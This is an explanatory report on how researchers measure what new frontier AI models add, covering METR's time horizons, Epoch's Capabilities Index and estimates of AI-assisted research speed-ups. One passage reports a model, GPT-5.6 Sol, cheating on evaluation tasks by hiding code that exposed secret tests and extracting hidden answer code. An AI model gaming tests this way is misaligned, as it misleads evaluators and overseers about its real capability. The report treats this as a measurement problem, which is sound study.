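# Measuring what each new frontier AI model adds to capability and to research progress

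## How a new model's contribution is defined

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code and, increasingly, actions on a computer. It learns its abilities from very large amounts of data rather than from rules that programmers write. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models and release new versions every few months. Researchers call a model a frontier model if it is at or near the highest capability available at its release. With each release, developers and outside evaluators try to work out how much the new model has added.

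A new model adds to capability if it scores higher than earlier models, so that AI can do something it could not do before. It adds to research progress if it helps researchers build the next model faster, by writing their code or running their experiments. A model can do either one alone. For example, one that drafts better contracts adds to capability even if it doesn't help anyone train a successor, and a cheap, fast model that scores no higher than earlier ones may still save a research team weeks of work.

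People use similar charts to argue that AI progress is fast, that it has accelerated, and that AI caused the acceleration. Someone can consistently accept that progress is fast but deny that it has accelerated, or accept that it has accelerated but attribute this to bigger budgets.

### Scores and test conditions

Most comparisons between models start from a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. The time horizon expresses ability as the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs.

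During a test, a model runs inside software called a harness, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A poor harness can hold back a good model or raise its costs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had this problem with costs when it set AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. Its harness gave the agents constant access to a cluster of high-end chips, and they ran so many experiments that the experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expected a better harness to reach the same improvements for much less.

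More training compute or more inference spending can raise a model's score. Training compute is the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. Inference spending is the cost of the computation the finished model uses while it works on a task. Two scores are therefore comparable only if one knows the training compute and inference spending for each.

### Level, rate and acceleration

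A level is a score at a given date. A rate is how many points the best score rises in a year, and acceleration is an increase in that rate. Suppose a developer releases three models six months apart, and they score 150, 154 and 162 on some index.

| Month | Score | Earlier trend (8 points a year) | Gain over predecessor | Gain over trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | – | – |
| 6 | 154 | 154 | 4 | 0 |
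| 12 | 162 | 158 | 8 | 4 |

The newest model scores 8 points above its predecessor but only 4 above the trend, because the earlier pace would have brought the score to 158 by then. At that pace of 8 points a year, the extra 4 points would have taken another six months, so the model arrives six months ahead of trend. The score rose at 16 points a year in the latest interval and 8 points a year in the baseline period, the earlier period used for comparison. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a slope ratio of 2.

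The apparent doubling of the pace rests on one model. The next model's score, six months later, would help show whether the change is real. A score of 162 would mean that the developer was back on the old trend line and the earlier high score was an outlier. A score of 166 would mean a one-off jump, with progress continuing at the old rate from a higher level. Only a score of around 170 would suggest that the faster rate had lasted.

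The research organisation Epoch AI tried to tell these patterns apart in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that goes to infinity at a finite date, to four measures of capability, then compared how well each curve predicted scores left out of the fitting. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines did best, with one for older models and one for the newer "reasoning" models. There was a jump between the two lines, and the second was roughly two to three times as steep. A single straight line fitted the fourth measure best, though that measure had only about a year of data from before the jump.

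More frequent releases can look like faster progress, because a chart of record scores then climbs more often. Epoch AI checked for this by filling in daily values between record-setting models, and its main conclusions held. It also took the logarithm of time horizons, because they have grown by repeated doubling, which curves upward on a plain scale of hours even at a constant pace. The logarithm turns steady doubling into a straight line, so an acceleration shows up only if the doubling time gets shorter.

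### Causes other than AI assistance

The invented scores above don't show what caused the 4 extra points. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for why a real model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, seemed to be ahead of trend. First, the result might have been a fluke, or a developer catching up after lagging behind. Second, Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which brings future capability forward but can't be repeated indefinitely. Third, the model might have picked up general skills for long tasks, in which case further fast gains should follow. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so much more productive that they were progressing faster. Only the fourth explanation involves AI speeding up AI research, and Todd thought a fluke or a large training run was more plausible.

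New training methods can also raise the rate, as probably happened with reasoning models in 2024. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a rule scores the results, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A reasoning model has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes this as a training breakthrough that let models use more computation productively on hard problems.

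Epoch AI's faster trend begins around when these models appeared, but Epoch AI could not isolate one cause because heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at inference and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. Its three accelerating measures also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may not have sped up as much for abilities that are harder to check.

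### From assistance to a more capable successor

A model speeds up the development of the next one through several steps. It does part of a researcher's job, so the research group gets more done. The extra work yields better training methods, which combine with training compute and data to produce a more capable successor. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. The strength of the whole feedback loop is the product of these elasticities, so one small elasticity is enough to make the loop weak.

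Gains can shrink a good deal on the way. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, pointed out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If code takes up half of a researcher's week and the other half goes on as before, even instant code can only double what that researcher gets done. (Kwa still estimated an uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's output, of more than 2, on the assumption that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.)

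Making researchers more productive does not speed up the whole laboratory by the same factor, because progress also needs other inputs, especially compute. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in labour productivity, but Todd preferred an estimate of 1.6 times and thought this would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Researchers who have ideas twice as fast may just wait longer for the chips to test them.

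Better methods can also run into limits. Suppose training has two necessary processes of equal cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that process's cost to almost nothing nearly halves the total, but progress then stalls until someone improves the other process. Some methods are also near a ceiling. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its use of the chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", bursts of faster progress that may not last.

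*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) combines many of these losses into one quantity, the fraction of a potential gain that survives the development process. AI-written work may fail evaluation, be unsafe to run, or never make it into the next model. The fraction does not measure how autonomous the AI is. A laboratory where people check and adopt AI contributions efficiently can keep more of the gain than one whose agents work alone and produce little usable work.

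### When the loop would sustain itself

This loop is usually called "recursive self-improvement", but people use the term very differently. METR (2026) noted that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development without any human involvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which capability growth keeps speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing.

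They define algorithmic efficiency, or software efficiency, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. They estimate that this efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return to research at 1. Capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, and they assume that better methods raise capability just as more compute would. By this rough calibration, acceleration sustains itself if one extra index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

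There is almost no direct evidence on how much research effort an index point adds, and METR called the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. As a check, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, though they think it is very likely too high. They assumed that uplift was about zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, so a fourfold gain spread over those points is about 9% per point.

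Multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.6. At that strength, a 10% gain in efficiency would lead to a further gain of about 6% in the next round and a little under 4% in the round after. The gains would keep shrinking, though AI would still be adding to progress throughout. The claim that AI has caused some acceleration is therefore much weaker than the claim that acceleration now sustains itself, and evidence for one should not be treated as evidence for the other. The calibration also applies to only one point in time, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is probably rising.

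### The missing comparison

Attribution means deciding how much of a change AI assistance caused and how much came from compute, staff, data or anything else. It requires a counterfactual, the progress that would have happened without the model, which nobody can observe. For example, Anthropic built its recent models with Claude's help, and there is no company with the same people and chips but no Claude to compare it with.

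In the invented example, the same scores are consistent with different contributions from AI. If the model that scored 162 would have scored 158 without AI assistance, as the old trend predicts, AI contributed 4 points. If the developer also bought far more training compute and would have reached 161 without AI, AI contributed only 1 point. If research had been getting harder and progress was about to slow, so that the developer would have reached only 156 without AI, AI contributed 6 points, which is more than the gain over trend.

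AI assistance could be contributing a lot even if the trend line is perfectly straight, because progress might have slowed without it. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors that steady progress takes ever more research effort. AI developers have been adding inputs quickly, with staff growing by an estimated factor of around two to three a year, but AI assistance may also have been making up for ideas that are harder to find. Burtsev similarly argues that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying feedback, since a big budget can produce fast progress without it, and the feedback can begin while its effects are still too slow to notice.

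An experiment could in principle supply the missing comparison by having people do some tasks with AI and others without it. Such experiments have become hard to run even with individual programmers. METR (2026) reported that selection effects obscured the true speed-up in its second study of open-source developers, since it could be much higher among the people and tasks that dropped out of the sample. Even an accurate result would cover only the people in the study, and all the later steps in the chain would still have to be estimated.

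The alternative is to start from the capability trend and subtract what human research and training compute contributed. METR notes that this evidence always comes late, since a gain becomes visible only once a finished model has it. METR used this method in its 2026 investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the investigation found the pace of progress had roughly doubled and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason. Even with so much access to internal data, the size of AI's contribution remained uncertain. "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in response, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

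## METR's time horizon: the length of tasks models can complete

Separating AI's contribution from that of compute and staff requires a capability trend that covers several years. Ordinary benchmarks rarely last long enough to provide one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon reach top marks, and the harder test that follows uses a different scale, so the scores can't be combined into one trend. METR avoided this problem by placing tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them.

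If a model has a time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on test tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its current values. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as how long a model can work on its own.

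### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

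METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no successful human attempt at a task, a researcher estimates its length.

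The model attempts each task inside a harness, usually six to eight times. METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks that produce a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards 0% for very long ones:

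p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task and t is the human time for that task. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight hours to 16.

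The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the first bracket is 1/4. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, values that roughly reproduce METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. Because the curve is so shallow, this is only about a tenth of the 50% horizon. On the same curve, the model has a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task.

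A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Many of the tasks are variations on one another, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the fit on thousands of random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The interval shows roughly how much the horizon might have differed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind.

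### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table gives the horizons of some leading models. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from a recalculation METR (2026) published in January. METR (2026) gave the value for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported its interval.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
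| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
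| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | at the limit of reliable measurement |

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. The original paper found 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240. METR's January figures compare the old set of tasks with an enlarged one, over three periods:

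| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, with old values for the earliest models |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter for more recent models on both sets of tasks, which suggests that progress has sped up. The doubling time since 2019 includes the fast recent years, so the doubling time for the earliest years alone must be even longer.

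The measured growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. The horizon grew by only about half a doubling in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then doubled six times in the 18 months between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. A trend that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the slow stretch, so it shows faster growth than one that starts in 2023. The change of pace fits with the arrival of reasoning models, around which Epoch AI also found a break in its formal tests across several measures. The evidence used to be thin, though. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, points out that METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 rested on six data points.

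Human time may also be an uneven scale for measuring how difficult tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the rapid growth in horizons since 2024 may come from the uneven scale. This can't explain the growth from one hour to 12, which lies above that range.

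### What one new model's value can show

Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5. Its time horizon is 320 minutes, about 1.5 times GPT-5's 214 minutes. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 0.58, so the horizon grew by 0.58 of a doubling. At this pace, a full doubling would take 109 / 0.58, or 188 days. That is about twice METR's 89-day doubling time for the trend since 2024, which might suggest that progress had slowed sharply.

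The intervals are too wide to support that conclusion. GPT-5's runs from 117 to 480 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 170 to 729, so most of each interval overlaps with the other. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the true horizon could have nearly halved, quadrupled, or changed by anything in between.

The errors in the two models' horizons are closely related because both models took the same tasks, and a batch of unusually easy ones would raise both horizons. Comparing the models task by task would therefore give a narrower range for the difference between them. Overlapping intervals also don't prove that two models are equally capable. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives the example of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart. Their intervals overlap substantially, although the later model was plainly more capable.

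The same errors matter much less over a longer period. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 6.5 times in about 32 months, or once every five months. If that total were off by one doubling, the doubling time would still be between roughly four and six months. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by less than one doubling, so an error of that size would be larger than the measured gain.

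Fitting a line through many models also averages out some of the errors specific to each. Errors that all the models share, such as those from tasks that are all too easy, shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon.

### Revisions to past values

The slope can still change when METR changes the tasks. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or updated had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. METR also moved the tests to different software, which had relatively little effect on the horizons.

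The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for the older models and higher ones for the newer models made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days without any new model. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and regards them as an improvement overall.

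The revision also changes the comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On the old tasks, their horizons were 138 and 289 minutes, a gain of 1.07 doublings in 109 days, or one doubling every 102 days. With the new tasks, the rate is one doubling every 188 days. The latest step therefore looks slightly faster than the trend since 2024 under the old values but much slower under the new ones.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had penalized large values of β, a common technique called regularization that stops a fit from following noise too closely. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak models. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January values above for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high.

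The same analysis showed how sensitive the newest values are to reasonable choices. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks, and the logistic curve can accommodate those failures only by becoming shallower, which stretches the 50% horizon. When METR pretended that the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the pretended results were better than the real ones. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, which a developer might in principle have trained on, cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

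Errors in the human times also affect the time horizon. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, because an overestimate moves a task up the list. A rough correction for this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon to between seven and eight hours, with great uncertainty.

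Most of these adjustments lower the newest models' 50% horizons and have less effect on older ones, so they would weaken the case for a recent acceleration. The adjusted horizons mostly stay within the published intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these adjustments. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR also warned on Twitter that the result was very noisy.

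### The ceiling of the task suite

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, and it is running out of the latter. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, fewer take over 16, and none takes over 30. METR has human times for only five of those 31 and relies on estimates for the others. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

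With so few hard tasks, decisions about a handful of attempts can greatly change the result. This happened in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests its answer had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

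METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Each way of scoring attempts that involve cheating has a drawback. Counting them as failures may understate a model's ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The highest resulting time horizon estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is about 20 months of progress.

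METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models. OpenAI supplied some of those scores. Its communications and legal staff also had to approve the post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements of public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Longer tasks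 allow METR to measure more capable models, but it is harder to time people on them, so the new measurements depend heavily on how accurate METR's estimates of task length are.

### Unrealistic tasks and selected testers

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart is almost useless for judging whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He first objects that the tasks are contrived. Software has to be able to score them, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. They involve no cooperation or competition with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin takes these differences from METR's own paper and credits METR for disclosing them.

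To find out how much this matters, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed while the model worked. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length. But their performance improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This supports using the horizon to compare rates of progress, at least within the range of messiness that the suite covers. It doesn't show that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of ordinary office work. METR also says that performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

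The November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results from actual workplaces are similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a 46% success rate on its own research tasks of two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that horizons on such work are far below extrapolations of METR's chart.

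Witkin's other main objection is that METR bases its human times on a very small and biased sample of its peers. The original paper used over 800 timed attempts, but 249 were on tasks lasting less than a minute. Of the 558 attempts on longer tasks, only 286 succeeded, and METR's model still does not account for the failures. Most of the testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

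METR agrees that the choice of people makes a large difference. In an experiment with METR's own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers. A repair that took a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between seven and 24 minutes. The models succeeded as often as METR would expect based on the contractors' times, but less often than it would expect based on the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

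If every human time were wrong by the same factor, every horizon would be wrong by that factor too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Even a tenfold error would shift the trend by only 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years at seven months each. An error that varies with task length is more serious because it changes the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a possible example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects. They measured a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the published times, which were meant to reflect how long experienced maintainers would take, were underestimated more for easy problems than for hard ones.

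The small number of tasks is a related weakness. Frontier progress in 2025 was mainly at horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of the original tasks fell in that range. One of the original paper's authors, replying under the forum post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. That many tasks may be enough to estimate a trend over six years, but they provide little evidence for comparing two models released a few months apart.

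### The 50% criterion

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about large language models, published a critique of METR's method with Ernest Davis in 2025. He returned to the subject in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. His main objection is to the 50% success rate. He considers unreliability the central problem of generative AI, and a model that fails half the tasks of a given length is not reliable at that length. He also disputes that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, because the existing tasks would still be hard enough if METR required 80% or 95% success.

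Requiring a higher success rate makes the time horizon much shorter, but in METR's original data it barely changed the growth rate. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, yet they doubled every 204 days, while the 50% horizons doubled every 207. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability, but this is an assumption.

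Marcus is right that the 80% horizon leaves more room below the suite's ceiling. For Claude Opus 4.6 it is a little over an hour, and the suite still has plenty of harder tasks. But errors in human times tend to push the 80% horizon down, and fitting other reasonable curves can raise it by as much as 100% for recent models.

Marcus also points out that the chart covers software tasks, not general intelligence. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, often with less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

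He also suspects that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and better harnesses, and less from scaling up the models. METR always tests a model together with a harness, and two of the five models it ran in both its old and new test software scored significantly higher in the old one. A longer horizon therefore shows that the combination of model and harness has improved, but it takes a separate test to measure how much of the gain came from the model.

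## Epoch's Capabilities Index: many benchmarks on one scale

METR had to write its own tasks and pay people to do them, and most of the tasks involve software. Epoch AI's approach is cheaper and broader because it combines existing results from benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge and other areas. But harder benchmarks keep replacing saturated ones, so models from different years have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded, presents a method for comparing such models. Epoch AI now uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic computes its own version with internal results added.

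### Linking models that took different tests

The method gives each model one number for its capability and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. It assumes that scores follow an S-curve much like the one METR uses:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and σ is the same function as in METR's formula. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A benchmark has a steep slope if its questions are all about equally hard, because a small increase in capability can then take a model from failing most of them to passing most.

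Suppose four models have taken two benchmarks, X and Y, but only B and C have taken both.

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| D | – | 88% | 3 |

The scale needs a starting point, so X gets a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A, B and C score 50%, 73% and 88% on X, which are σ(0), σ(1) and σ(2), so their capabilities are 0, 1 and 2. C scores 50% on Y, so Y's difficulty equals C's capability, 2. B is one unit below that and scores 12%, which is σ(−2), so Y's slope is 2. D scores 88% on Y, which is σ(2), so with a slope of 2, D is one unit above Y's difficulty, at 3. D is therefore 3 units more capable than A, although they have no test in common.

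Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because too few scores would connect it to the rest. They chose WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense language understanding, as the scale's starting point. The published index uses a different scale, on which one of the original units equals about 24 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150.

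The same index score can mean very different results on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index score of 142 got 78% on a set of mock math competition problems but 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

A single number per model explains benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The index therefore misses some real differences in what developers specialise in.

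The index also agrees well with METR's results. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, which accounted for 85% of the variation. On that line, the time horizon doubles with roughly every 4.5 points on the published index, so a steady rise in points corresponds to a constant doubling time.

### The record since GPT-4

The table lists the models that set a record when they came out, using data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because they define the scale.

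| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0 to 128.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
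| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0 to 151.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9 to 152.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7 to 159.7 |
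| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

GPT-5.5 Pro came out 49 days after GPT-5.4 Pro and scored 3.2 points higher. At the recent trend of roughly 15 points a year, scores would rise only 2.0 points in 49 days. The gain is equivalent to over 23 points a year, which could look like a clear acceleration.

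The two scores' intervals are too wide to rule out a gain of 2.0 points. If the errors in the scores were independent, the 90% interval for the gain would run from about −1 to 7 points. As with METR's horizons, shared tests probably make the true interval narrower, but it would have to be less than a third as wide to exclude 2.0.

The next record came from Claude Fable 5, whose gain was well below the trend. It arrived 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro and added only 0.8 points, a rate of about 6 points a year. Together, the two steps added 3.9 points in 96 days, almost exactly 15 points a year. No model in the dataset had beaten Claude Fable 5 by mid-August. The trend line was then 2 points above its score, a gap still within the range Epoch AI would expect.

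A model's score can also change long after its release. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead, the news site ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for it and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September both were more than a point higher. An earlier Epoch AI dataset put Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but the September data puts GPT-5.2 slightly ahead. Scores shift because new results change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, which changes the score of every model that took them. The difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

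### When the pace changed

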